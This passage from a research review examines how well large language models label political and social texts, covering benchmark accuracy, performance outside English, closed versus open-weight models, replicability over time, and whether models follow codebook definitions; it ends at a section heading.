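The most impressive scores come from a test without human reference labels. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a public set of tests for cheap models. The first test contains 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research, which models sort into sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. A post entered the test only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, and Haman then checked every label.

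Haman tested 59 models in September 2025, and the ten best agreed with these labels on 97% to 99.8% of the posts. GPT-3.5 agreed on 79.6% of the posts in the half of the test that was balanced across the five categories. Labelling 50,000 posts with one of the ten best models would cost between $1.18 and $5.10. At those rates, labelling the 6.2 million tweets once would cost between about $150 and $630, compared with nearly $9,000 with GPT-4.

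The models had the most trouble with sarcasm. On the balanced half of the test, the average model identified 52% of the sarcastic posts and at least 93% of the posts in every other category. In one example, the writer is "deeply impressed" that two minutes of mindfulness raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 of the 59 models classified this as sarcasm, and the rest classified it as sincere praise. The other half contained only sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Most of the ten best models labelled at least 99% of these correctly, while Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, labelled 4% correctly.

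These results are good evidence that cheap models can now recognize irony that GPT-3.5 missed, but much weaker evidence that they can replace human coders. The labels are the ones three leading models agreed on, and seven of the ten best performers came from Google or OpenAI, whose models also wrote the posts. Haman's check could catch an obvious mistake, but he did not have people label the posts independently. He describes the scores as agreement with a documented procedure on clear cases and does not claim that the models match trained coders. Real collections also contain posts that are hard to classify, which the unanimity rule was meant to exclude.

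## Performance in languages other than English

Most of the tests so far used English texts. Recent models label political texts in most European languages, and in a few others such as Turkish and Korean, about as well as English ones. In several African languages, GPT-4 Turbo, a model from early 2024, did clearly worse than classifiers trained for the task. Low scores in languages other than English sometimes arise because the categories are hard in any language, or because coders in different countries read the codebook differently.

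### Why English results may not carry over

Language models have far more text to learn from in English than in Tsonga, a language of southern Africa with about 7 million speakers. In an early study, *ChatGPT Beyond English*, Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on seven kinds of language task in 37 languages. It generally did worse than models trained for each task. The tasks included finding names and answering questions, which are quite different from applying a codebook.

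ChatGPT may also have less information about politics in countries where English is not the main language. For example, a Dutch socialist politician tweeted that a basic income would be 760 euros a month and would replace unemployment benefits and sick pay, called this crazy, and added the hashtag #Tegenlicht. Dutch readers would probably recognize the hashtag as the name of a television documentary series. A model trained mostly on English text may have much less information about that series than about American programmes.

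Researchers tend to write their prompts in English even when the texts are in another language, and political terms may not mean the same thing in both. "Liberal" usually means left-wing in the United States, but in the Netherlands it suggests a party that favors free markets.

Comparable reference labels are the hardest part of testing a model across languages. A study of ten countries usually needs ten sets of native-speaking coders, and if the Spanish coder applies a label more readily than the German one, the model will seem worse at Spanish. Törnberg's party-guessing test in eleven countries avoided this problem because the correct party was already known, but most concepts have no correct answer known in advance.

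### GPT-4 in four countries

*Large language models as a substitute for human experts* (Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg, 2024) compared GPT-4 with expert coders on tweets and news articles from the United States, Chile, Germany and Italy. Both judged whether each text was political, as well as its negativity, sentiment and ideology. GPT-4 agreed with the experts up to 95% of the time. Its accuracy was only very slightly lower on texts that were not in English, and fell more on the longer news articles.

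They also tried a hybrid procedure in which GPT-4 labels every text several times and a human expert decides the cases where its labels differ. This raised accuracy, and it is a sensible way to use limited expert time. However, it can't catch errors that GPT-4 makes every time, which were most of the errors in the tests by Pangakis and colleagues. The expert also has to read the language, so a researcher who doesn't read Italian still needs someone who does.

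For text collections too large to label with GPT-4, Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg trained smaller classifiers on either the experts' labels or GPT-4's. The two sets of classifiers gave almost identical results.

### Arguments about basic income and pensions

Gielens, Sowula and Leifeld (2025), in *Goodbye Human Annotators?*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on the harder task of finding particular arguments in policy debates. They used Dutch tweets from 2014 to 2016 about a universal basic income and German newspaper articles from 1993 to 2001 about pension reform, all of which people had already coded for earlier studies. They took the ten most common arguments in each debate, such as the worry that a basic income encourages freeriding, and asked the model which of them each text discussed. They wrote the instructions in English but kept the descriptions of the arguments in Dutch or German.

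| | Dutch tweets | German newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,282 | 537 |
| Accuracy | 91.7% | 78.7% |
| Precision | 58.6% | 41.3% |
| Recall | 58.6% | 60.1% |

Accuracy is much higher than precision and recall because each argument is absent from most texts. Recall ranged from 24% for one argument to 81% for another.

Precision would probably be even lower on the full collection of tweets, because the researchers sampled only tweets that contained at least one of the ten arguments. The scores imply that each argument was present in about 10% of the sampled tweets on average, and that the model wrongly reported it in about 4.6% of the others. In the full collection, even the most common arguments occur in only 1% to 2% of tweets. If the model's false positive rate stayed the same, it would make about 12 correct and 45 false detections per 1,000 tweets for an argument present in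 2% of them, a precision of about 21%.

Gielens and colleagues ran the model five times and tried counting an argument as present only if the model found it in at least three runs. Precision rose and recall fell by almost the same amount, so the rule is useful mainly to someone who cares more about false positives than about missed arguments.

The study included no English texts, so it can't show whether Dutch and German caused these results, and there are other likely causes. Human coders of the tweets had reached an average kappa of only 0.43, so two people would often have disagreed about the same arguments. The model also did worse on professionally written articles than on messy tweets. Gielens and colleagues suspect that the articles were too long, a problem Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg had also found, and suggest splitting them into shorter pieces.

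They conclude that human annotators are still needed for now, but that depends on which annotators the researcher can get. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues compared several models with outsourced coders, using expert labels of Spanish news articles as the benchmark. The models were consistently closer to the experts than the coders were on five tasks, including spotting subtle political criticism. The early result about crowd workers therefore seems to hold in Spanish too.

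### Sentiment from Arabic to Tsonga

In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on 15 datasets in 12 languages, with almost 48,000 tweets, headlines and Reddit comments. The short English prompts named the language of the text.

One study tested GPT on three tasks, each in English and in a widely spoken language from another family, and GPT did about equally well in both. On sentiment, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.72 in Arabic and 0.69 in English. On emotions, the best versions scored 0.79 in Indonesian and 0.78 in English, and on offensive posts, 0.76 in Turkish and 0.75 in English. The tweets and coders differed between languages, and the Indonesian task had five emotions where the English one had four, so small differences in score mean little, but a large drop outside English would have shown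 up.

The study also compares GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of 213 English headlines with people's ratings, for sentiment and four emotions on a scale from 1 to 7. The correlations range from 0.59 to 0.77, which is good evidence that the model can use a rating scale, but they don't show how well it performs in other languages.

Rathje and colleagues also ran a harder test, using tweets in eight African languages. They compared GPT with the best classifier from the study that had published the tweets. That classifier was a multilingual model related to BERT and trained on part of the same collection.

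| Language | Speakers (millions) | F1, best GPT version | F1, trained classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 57.5 | 0.646 | 0.640 | +0.006 |
| Kinyarwanda | 15 | 0.661 | 0.726 | −0.065 |
| Swahili | 220 | 0.560 | 0.657 | −0.097 |
| Yoruba | 55 | 0.681 | 0.800 | −0.119 |
| Hausa | 72 | 0.682 | 0.826 | −0.144 |
| Tsonga | 7 | 0.448 | 0.607 | −0.159 |
| Twi | 17.5 | 0.505 | 0.675 | −0.170 |
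| Igbo | 42 | 0.622 | 0.830 | −0.208 |

The classifier's score gives some idea of how hard the tweets were in each language. In Swahili, GPT scored 0.56 and a classifier trained on Swahili tweets scored only 0.66, so these tweets or their labels must be difficult. GPT's 0.62 in Igbo is probably a worse result, even though the score is higher, because the trained classifier reached 0.83 on the same kind of tweets. As in the earlier comparisons with BERT, the classifier had some advantage because it learned from the same coders' labels. The number of speakers was a poor guide to performance, since results were much better in Kinyarwanda than in Igbo, which has more speakers.

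GPT improved quickly in these languages. Its mean F1 rose from 0.455 with GPT-3.5 to 0.520 with GPT-4 and 0.600 with GPT-4 Turbo. On the Tsonga tweets, GPT-3.5 labelled only 29% correctly, worse than random guessing among three labels. Its F1 was 0.28, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4 Turbo. Over the same period, scores on English and Arabic sentiment fell slightly, apparently because the later versions more often labelled neutral tweets positive or negative.

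As a result, GPT-4 Turbo's average in the African languages (0.600) was nearly the same as its score in English (0.615). However, the trained classifiers averaged 0.72 on the African tweets, so GPT-4 Turbo still missed much in those tweets, and the similar scores do not mean that the gap had closed.

### Negative campaigning, with one coder per country

Researchers want language models to annotate text well in many languages because this would make large multilingual studies affordable. In *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models*, Hartman and Törnberg (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label attacks on opponents in 18 million tweets by parliamentarians in 19 European countries. The labeling cost $156, while hiring native speakers to do it would have been prohibitively expensive.

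Hartman and Törnberg tested the method across languages on political parties' Facebook posts from the 2014 and 2019 European election campaigns, which native speakers had coded for an earlier study. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was at least 88% in every country, and they describe its performance as consistent across all ten languages.

That seems too optimistic, because negative campaigning is rare in these posts. Labelling every post as not negative would be 88.9% accurate in Hungary and 95.9% accurate in Spain, slightly better than GPT-4o mini's 88.6% and 95.6%. Hartman and Törnberg also report weighted F1, which weights each label's F1 by how common the label is, so the more common label dominates the score.

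However, accuracy and weighted F1 together determine how the errors split between misses and false alarms. Accuracy gives the total number of errors, and only one split produces the reported weighted F1. The published figures are rounded, so the shares in the last column are approximate.

| Country | Posts | Negative, according to the coder | Share of these that GPT-4o mini found |
|---|---|---|---|
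| Germany | 1,373 | 46 | 48% |
| Austria | 823 | 81 | 41% |
| United Kingdom | 2,043 | 65 | 37% |
| Italy | 2,276 | 267 | 37% |
| Poland | 1,315 | 128 | 28% |
| Hungary | 1,339 | 148 | 22% |
| Spain | 2,394 | 98 | 10% |

The model missed most of the negative posts in the United Kingdom too, so the strict definition accounts for much of the problem. People also found it hard to apply. When 13 coders labelled the same 150 British posts, their alpha was only 0.46. But a strict definition doesn't explain why the model found about half of the negative posts in Germany and a tenth in Spain. GPT-4o mini is unlikely to read Spanish much worse than Polish or Hungarian. A more plausible explanation is that the Spanish coder counted milder criticism as negative than the others did. Each country had a single coder, so the data aren't enough to tell whether this is right.

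Whatever the cause, a comparison between countries would be misleading. The coders marked 4.1% of the Spanish posts and 3.4% of the German ones as negative. The same calculation implies that GPT-4o mini marked about 1.1% of the Spanish posts and 3.0% of the German ones as negative, which would reverse the order.

For the 18 million tweets, Hartman and Törnberg used a broader definition that counts any explicit attack on or criticism of an opposing party or candidate. On American tweets coded by a similar definition, GPT-4o mini's alpha with the human labels was as high as 0.855, compared with 0.79 between human coders. The definition they used therefore has strong support in English, but the check in other languages tested a different one. Six of the 16 languages in the study had no check at all. Hartman and Törnberg acknowledge this and repeat their analysis without those six.

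### Party manifestos in 32 languages

The Manifesto Project offers a better basis for comparing languages because its coders in every country follow the same handbook. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) had models assign each of 150,000 coded statements to one of the project's 56 categories. The statements came from 513 manifestos issued in 48 countries between 2018 and 2025. The models read them in the original language, with instructions in English.

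The task was hard in every language. The best of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the right category for 48% of statements in a subset of 30,000 that deliberately oversampled rare categories. English was no easier than the other languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right on 45% of the English statements and about 49% of the others, as calculated from the published totals. GPT-5.6 Sol was also slightly more accurate outside English, as were three of the four cheap models that labelled all 150,000 statements.

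| Language | Right category, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Right broad area, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 55.1% | 70.4% |
| Turkish | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Hungarian | 52.1% | 69.0% |
| Polish | 50.3% | 64.7% |
| English | 45.2% | 61.9% |
| French | 44.5% | 62.5% |
| Greek | 32.6% | 62.6% |

The right-hand column shows how often the model at least picked the right one of seven broad areas, such as the economy or welfare.

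Gemini 3.8 Flash did better in Hungarian, Turkish, Korean, Finnish and Estonian than in English, although none of the five is an Indo-European language. Hartman and Törnberg had suggested that Hungarian is hard for language models for that reason. The mix of topics varies from country to country, and some categories are much easier than others, so these differences should not be read as a ranking of the model's language skills.

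Greek is the only clear failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right broad area as often in Greek as in English, but chose the wrong category within that area far more often, so trouble reading Greek is unlikely to be the cause. Greek manifestos may contain more statements from categories that are easy to confuse, or their coders may have separated the categories differently. All the Greek statements come from 13 manifestos in one country, so a few coders' habits could affect the whole score. Li and Fang warn that the effects of language, country and the mix of labels can't be separated in these comparisons.

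Cheap models can still be less accurate outside English. Mistral Small 4 was 3 points less accurate overall in other languages than in English. In Korean, it identified the right broad area for only 27% of the statements, compared with 43% in English. Someone who chooses a model for its English scores and low price could easily miss this difference.

The 32 languages in Li and Fang's study are mostly European, but also include Hebrew, Turkish, Georgian, Armenian, Korean and Japanese. They do not include Arabic, Hindi or any African language. In the languages studied, the better models now perform almost as well as they do in English, at least on manifestos, which are carefully written. The results cannot show whether newer models have caught up with the trained classifiers in Igbo or Twi.

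### The language of the prompt

*ChatGPT as Your n-th Annotator* (Hamerlik, Šuppa and colleagues, 2024), which reports the earliest results from Slovak, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label stance in Slovak news. GPT-4 performed better, and prompts in Slovak produced better labels than prompts in English. Asking for an explanation also improved the labels, though it had lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on English movie reviews. The models also helped find inconsistencies in the annotation guidelines and the human labels.

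Some of the same researchers later ran a broader test on Slovak news about migration. In *The Brittle Compass*, Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 the same prompts in both languages. The models rated how relevant an article was to migration, judged whether a sentence concerned migration to, from or through Slovakia, and extracted the places migrants left and went to.

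| Task | Mean F1, English prompts | Mean F1, Slovak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the article to migration | 0.499 | 0.478 |
| Whether the sentence concerns Slovakia | 0.962 | 0.967 |
| Places of origin and destination | 0.792 | 0.810 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it was less than 2 points. The task mattered far more, with F1 about twice as high for the question about Slovakia as for the relevance of an article. The language can't explain this gap, since both sets of texts were in Slovak. The annotators themselves had agreed poorly about relevance, with an alpha of 0.33, and one category was much more common than the others.

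The prompt language could greatly raise or lower a particular model's score. With no examples in the prompt, switching from English to Slovak raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on places from 0.77 to 0.89 and lowered DeepSeek-V3's score on relevance from 0.54 to 0.29. Harvan and colleagues also tried to make reasoning models think in Slovak before answering, but only two ever did, and only Grok 3 mini did so consistently.

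Prompt language has a similarly small effect in other languages. When Rathje and colleagues translated their prompt for Indonesian tweets into Indonesian, GPT-4 Turbo's labels hardly changed, with a kappa of 0.95 between the two versions. In a pilot for *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025), GPT-4 did slightly better with English prompts on tweets in two South African languages, by 1.0% for Sepedi and 1.5% for Setswana. English prompts are therefore a reasonable default. They also let researchers use one prompt for every country, so differences between countries can't come from translating the instructions. If a codebook exists only in Slovak, there is little reason to translate it.

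### Translating the texts first

Before LLMs, translating everything into English was an obvious way to handle several languages, because researchers could then train one classifier instead of one for each language. LLMs remove that reason, so translation now makes sense only if the model performs so much better in English that the gain outweighs what is lost in translation.

Translating texts into English can reduce accuracy considerably when their meaning depends on local knowledge. *CulturALL* (2026) tests models on questions rooted in particular cultures. One setup answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in the original languages and 36.4% when the same questions were translated into English. The paper's explanation is that translation loses some of the cultural context. The benchmark tests question answering rather than text annotation, but translation probably also makes irony, slogans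 and allusions to local politicians harder to label.

Translating German, Turkish or Korean manifestos into English gains little, because good models already label the originals as well as they label English texts. Translation is more likely to help with languages such as Igbo or Tsonga, where GPT-4 Turbo was weak. But translations from these languages may also be poor, because translation systems, like labelling models, have little text in them to learn from. To test whether translation helps, a researcher could have native speakers label a few hundred texts and score the model against those labels on both the originals and the translations.

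## Closed models, open models and repeating a study later

In 2023 a team at Aarhus University in Denmark advised social scientists not to label texts with ChatGPT. Their preprint, *Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2023), reported that ChatGPT did worse than a small supervised classifier and warned that research using ChatGPT might not be repeatable six months later. The journal version, *Are chatbots reliable text annotators? Sometimes* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2025), only advises caution. ChatGPT's performance depended heavily on the task. The worry about repeating a study still applies to every closed model, and open models remove only part of it.

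### Political tweets and exemplars

The tweets came from about 360 American news organizations and dated from January 2021 to January 2023. The labeller had to decide whether each tweet had political content and whether it contained an "exemplar", a term in communication research for a person whom journalists mention to illustrate a story. For example, a tweet about two men rescued after 29 days at sea contains an exemplar, but a tweet about a school meals program does not. The team also counted people who merely comment on the news as exemplars.

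Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, several open models such as Google's FLAN-T5-XXL, and classifiers that they trained on human labels. The best classifier used DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. The researchers gave the LLMs either a generic prompt, which named only the possible labels, or a custom prompt, which also defined the category.

DistilBERT did best on exemplars in both versions of the study, and by a wide margin in the published one. In the preprint, the trained classifiers had an F1 of at least 0.83. GPT-4, with the generic prompt and no examples, found only about one exemplar in ten. Even if every tweet it marked had contained an exemplar, its F1 for that category would have been at most 0.18. Its accuracy in the preprint was still higher than the open LLMs' accuracy, because about 73% of those tweets had no exemplar.

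The generic prompt probably caused much of the problem. In everyday English an exemplar is someone worth imitating, and the prompt didn't specify that the researchers meant people mentioned in a news story. In the preprint, the custom prompt raised GPT-4's F1, but not to DistilBERT's level.

Even the custom prompt omitted one of the codebook's rules, which classed international news as non-political because the project was about American politics. One of the team's examples of a non-political tweet is about a politician's election to the Israeli parliament. The custom prompt printed in the appendix defines political content as anything that refers to a candidate, a party or an election. An LLM that followed this definition would be marked wrong on such a tweet, whereas DistilBERT could learn the exception from labelled tweets. There were few international tweets, so this can explain only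 a small part of the gap.

### What changed between the versions

| | Preprint, 2023 | Published version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2,900 for both tasks | 1,000 for each task |
| Coders per tweet | One student | Three students, with an expert settling disagreements |
| Alpha between coders, political content | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Alpha between coders, exemplars | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Share of tweets with political content | 50% | 25% |
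| Share of tweets with an exemplar | 27% | 43% |
| Best on political content | DistilBERT | DistilBERT and GPT-4 |
| Best on exemplars | DistilBERT | DistilBERT |

GPT-4 had caught up with DistilBERT on political content, which probably explains much of the change in the title. The better reference labels may have helped, but the share of political tweets had also halved. The article identifies the model only as "GPT-4", without a date, so an update by OpenAI could have contributed too.

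Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues tested the LLMs on only 200 tweets per task in the published version, so small differences between the models mean little. An accuracy of 90% on 200 tweets has a margin of error of about 4 points. That margin is far too small to explain the failure on exemplars.

They conclude that researchers don't have to choose between accuracy and open science, because a classifier that anyone can download and rerun did at least as well as ChatGPT. That is true for a team that can afford the training labels. In this study, three people each labelled 1,000 tweets per task. With 250 labelled texts, the BERT classifiers in the Pennsylvania study missed most of the positives. A researcher with a small budget and several categories may well have to choose between accuracy and open science.

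### What a researcher cannot control

GPT-4 is a closed model. OpenAI runs it on its own servers and has not published its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Researchers can send it texts but can't keep a copy of the model. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, publish the weights, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and run the models. Many researchers call these models open source.

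Fang and colleagues warn that the company behind a closed model can change it without telling anyone. Earlier versions may then be hard to recover. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, point out that OpenAI silently updates models whose names contain "latest", such as GPT-5.5-chat-latest.

In their 2023 study, Gilardi and colleagues used "gpt-3.5-turbo", a name that OpenAI has given to several successive versions, so someone who sent the same tweets to that name a year later was using a different model. Törnberg's study, also from 2023, used the more precise name "gpt-4-0314", which identifies the version of March 14, 2023. Researchers can repeat his study with that version only as long as OpenAI keeps it running, because nobody else has the weights.

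According to the European Open Source AI Index, there are calls to preserve a closed model each time a company retires one, most recently Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, but preservation goes against the companies' business interests. In communication research, the essay *Newer, larger, better?* gives the replacement of GPT-4 by GPT-5 as an example of a change that breaks replication.

French researchers were among the first to argue against closed models. In a 2023 preprint subtitled "Mind the Hype!", Étienne Ollion and three colleagues reviewed the early studies and concluded that "evidence about their effectiveness remains partial" (quoted in Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues). *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (Ollion, Shen and colleagues, 2024) then discussed the merits and limits of closed models in social science. Arnault Chatelain, a co-author of the preprint, told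 Polytechnique Insights in *Is generative AI a boon for research* that LLMs are good at detecting an article's tone but much less effective at harder tasks, such as detecting rhetorical forms.

Critics of closed models complain about performance, cost and lack of control, and newer models can fix only the first two problems. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues still called closed models "prohibitively expensive" for large datasets in 2025. By September of that year, Haman could have labelled 50,000 posts for about five dollars or less. But researchers still can't keep a copy of a closed model. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) therefore still ask psychologists to put open models first and to standardize how they report their use of LLMs. *Newer, Larger, Better?* (2026) adds that scholars who rely on a few companies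 lose some of their autonomy.

Most developers who publish a model's weights do not fully disclose its training data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera name the OLMo models, from the research institute AI2, as the only notable exception. Contamination is therefore about as hard to rule out for open-weight models such as Llama or Gemma as for GPT-4.

Data protection depends on where the model runs. A researcher who runs Gemma on a university computer can label confidential interviews without sending them to anyone. But many people use open models through a website or a paid API, which sends the texts to another company, as ChatGPT does. HuggingChat, which Alizadeh and colleagues recommend as an easy way to use an open model, is one such website. It is fine for public tweets but should not be the default for interviews.

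### Running the same task months later

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) provide the main evidence that a model's labels change over time. They ran the same labelling tasks on the same models repeatedly over several months, and the results varied enough to affect both the estimates computed from the labels and their statistical significance. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe this work in detail.

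The researchers also had crowd workers repeat the tasks. The workers' results varied less from round to round than those of the language models, except for a Llama model installed on the researchers' own computer, whose results varied less than the workers'.

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling judge any method of labelling texts by whether someone else can regenerate exactly the same labels and whether the results depend on one particular tool. Crowd labels fail the first test because nobody can rehire the same thousands of workers. They pass the second because a different crowd gives similar averages, as Benoit and colleagues found. Closed LLMs fail both because their output varies and the model can become unavailable.

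Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but object that the comparison favors people, because it sets several models against a single pool of crowd workers, which will naturally vary less. A fair test would use a newly hired group of coders every month, some of them trained by different researchers. This is a good objection, and the closure of MTurk strengthens it, since a company can withdraw a pool of workers just as it can withdraw a model.

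Pangakis and colleagues found almost no drift in GPT-4's labelling between April and November 2023. The test covered only one model over seven months, but it shows that large changes are not inevitable.

The findings are easier to reconcile if the two teams measured different things, because a study's conclusions can change while a model's scores stay the same. Suppose 100 tweets oppose Section 230, 50 by Democrats and 50 by Republicans. In April a model finds 40 of the Democrats' tweets and 30 of the Republicans'. In November it finds 30 of the Democrats' and 40 of the Republicans'. Its recall is 70% both times, but Democrats seem more opposed to the law in April and Republicans seem more opposed in November. A researcher who reruns an old study should therefore compare the final estimates as well as the F1 scores.

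### How good open models have become

Alizadeh and colleagues found that open models came close to GPT-3.5 but usually did worse. The best of them, the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, beat GPT-3.5 on five of eleven tasks. The much smaller Llama 3 8B did about as well as GPT-4 on questions with two possible answers.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled examples, made open models more accurate. With 100 examples, the accuracy of Google's FLAN-T5 XL rose by an average of 12.4%. With around 250, it was nearly as accurate as a GPT-3.5 that hadn't been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 itself on 100 examples raised its accuracy more, by 19.1%, but the fine-tuned model stays on OpenAI's servers and the researcher can't archive it.

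By May 2026 the gap between open and commercial models was small on most tasks. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* compares five open models, all run on one laptop with 32 GB of memory, with four commercial models on 34 political science tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average F1 at 0.668, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.660. Gemma 4 31B, the best open model, reached 0.648. On 9 of the 34 tasks, the best open model matched or beat the best commercial one.

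The commercial models' lead was larger on complicated tasks:

| Type of task | F1, best commercial model | F1, best local model |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels and a short codebook | 0.740 | 0.735 |
| Many labels, or several labels per text | 0.605 | 0.555 |

These figures are for whichever model did best on each task, so a researcher who has to choose a model in advance would usually do somewhat worse with either kind.

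Saving money is no longer a strong reason to use a local model. Confidentiality and the ability to keep the model are better reasons. Producing the more than 16,000 labels for all 34 tasks cost about $4 with GPT-5.4 nano and would cost about $71 with GPT-5.5. Time can be a reason not to use a local model. Gemma 4 31B took about 29 minutes to label a typical set of 500 texts. At that speed, the laptop would need three and a half months to label the 2.6 million tweets about content moderation. The faster Gemma 4 26B, which was nearly as accurate on average, would need about 25 days.

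### What a fixed version guarantees

A researcher who saves an open model's weights can give other people exactly the same model ten years later. A dated version of a closed model protects against unannounced updates, but only until the company retires it. Neither approach guarantees the same labels because, as Fang and colleagues note, hardware and software can also affect the output.

The name of an open model can also be too vague for someone repeating a study. Developers and users often compress the weights so that a model fits on a smaller computer, and a compressed copy may give slightly different answers. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* records the compression for most of its local models, along with the software version and the type of laptop. A replicator who knew only that a study used Gemma 4 would have to guess these details.

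Timoneda and Vallejo Vera think researchers should stop expecting identical labels. They propose running a task several times, reporting the average score and its spread, and counting a replication as successful if its score falls within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations. In their tests, Gemma 4 labelled political advertising three times, with F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144.

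Accepting small differences is sensible, but two standard deviations is a poor margin. For these three scores it is only about 0.002, so a replication with an F1 of 0.509 would fail even though the difference is too small to matter to researchers. A model whose scores varied widely would get a wide margin, which would make its results easy to replicate. The margin should instead depend on how large a difference would matter for the study's conclusion.

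Fixing a model's version also preserves its mistakes, and it does not show whether another reasonable model would lead to the same conclusion. To check this, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend labelling the texts with several open models from different developers and comparing the results.

Repeating an annotation study requires the original texts as well as the model. Twitter's rules allowed Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues to share only the identification numbers of their tweets, so anyone who wants to rerun DistilBERT or GPT-4 must first retrieve the tweets, and some may no longer exist. Researchers can partly make up for missing tweets by publishing each label with the identification number of its text. Others can then repeat the statistical analysis without the model or the tweets, although they can't check whether the labels were right.

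## Whether models follow the researcher's definitions

A researcher who saves the codebook and the model can repeat a study, but the labels may depend little on the codebook. An LLM has learned the ordinary meaning of a word like "protest" from its training text, and it can label news articles by that meaning instead of the researcher's definition. This may not show up in the model's performance scores, because the two meanings lead to the same label for most articles.

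In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compared how existing codebooks define a protest. These included those for ACLED, a hand-coded dataset on violence and protest; CAMEO, a scheme for turning news reports into records of political events; and the Crowd Counting Consortium, which covers protests in the United States.

| | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
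| Minimum size | Three people | One person, by implication | None |
| Violence by the protesters | Excluded | Included, as a riot | Included |
| Gathering in favor of a policy | Excluded | Coded as diplomatic cooperation | Coded as a rally |
| Labor strike | Excluded | Included | Not coded |
| Online protest | Excluded | Not mentioned | Included |

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 articles and uses the ACLED definition of a protest, which excludes events where the protesters turn violent. Of these articles, 180 report peaceful protests and 20 report protests that the definition excludes. A model that does not apply the definition and labels all 200 as protests has an accuracy of 98% and an F1 of 0.95, even though it mislabels all 20 articles about violent protests.

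Halterman and Keith trace labelling errors either to a rule missing from the codebook or to the labeller misapplying an existing rule. Human coders tend to expose missing rules because they ask early on whether labor strikes count or how many people make a protest. An LLM produces a plausible label without asking, so researchers can easily skip defining the category. One of their examples is their own 2021 study, in which a model judged whether Indian police had failed to intervene in communal violence, although nobody had defined "intervene" for it.

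### Seven tests with three codebooks

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2025) tested whether models apply the rules written in a codebook. They used three English datasets with real codebooks, covering political violence in Pakistan (BFRS), protests in the United States, and party manifestos. They tested four open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

They first rewrote each codebook in a fixed format. Every category has a label, a short definition, clarifications of what it includes and excludes and, where available, an example that fits and one that doesn't. The prompt ends with a reminder to return only a label.

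The exclusions often go against ordinary usage. In the Pakistan codebook, a clash between a crowd and the police is generally a "violent political demonstration", not a riot. The preprint of *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) includes an example that most English speakers would call a riot, in which a mob beat up police officers who had raided a gambling den.

The table gives the weighted F1 of Mistral 7B, one of the two models that went through the whole procedure.

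| | Violence in Pakistan | US protests | Party manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of a text | 28 words | 437 words | 16 words |
| Categories in the codebook | 12 | 8 | 142 |
| F1, always choosing the commonest category | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| F1, original codebook | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| F1, rewritten codebook | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| F1, after training on labelled texts | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

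Halterman and Keith had hoped for an F1 above 0.7, but without training neither model scored that high on any dataset. With the original protest codebook, Mistral did no better than a program that always picks the most common category.

Four of the seven tests need no reference labels, so a researcher can run them before paying anyone to label texts. Three of these check basic abilities: whether the model returns only permitted labels, whether it can name the category when shown a definition copied from the codebook, and whether it can label the codebook's own examples. Three of the four models did well on these. The fourth test changes the order of the categories, which should not affect the labels, but some labels changed for every model.

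The other three tests check more directly whether a model uses the definitions. In one, Halterman and Keith added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both the note and the sentence are present. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rarely got all four combinations right. In the other two tests, the researchers replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", or swapped the names so that each stood above a different definition. Both models scored lower on both tests, so they had been relying partly on the names.

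With parts of the Pakistan codebook removed, Mistral did worse when given the names and definitions (an F1 of 0.20) than when given the names alone (0.29). It did much better with the full codebook than with either reduced version, so the clarifications, examples and reminder together were useful.

Halterman and Keith also read a sample of Mistral's answers. For a manifesto sentence that supported more spending on education, the model answered "welfare", with education as an alternative, although the welfare entry includes the rule "This category excludes education." It labelled the event in one article a rally, apparently because the first sentence contained the word "rally", although the event was a demonstration by the codebook's definition.

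### What training teaches a model

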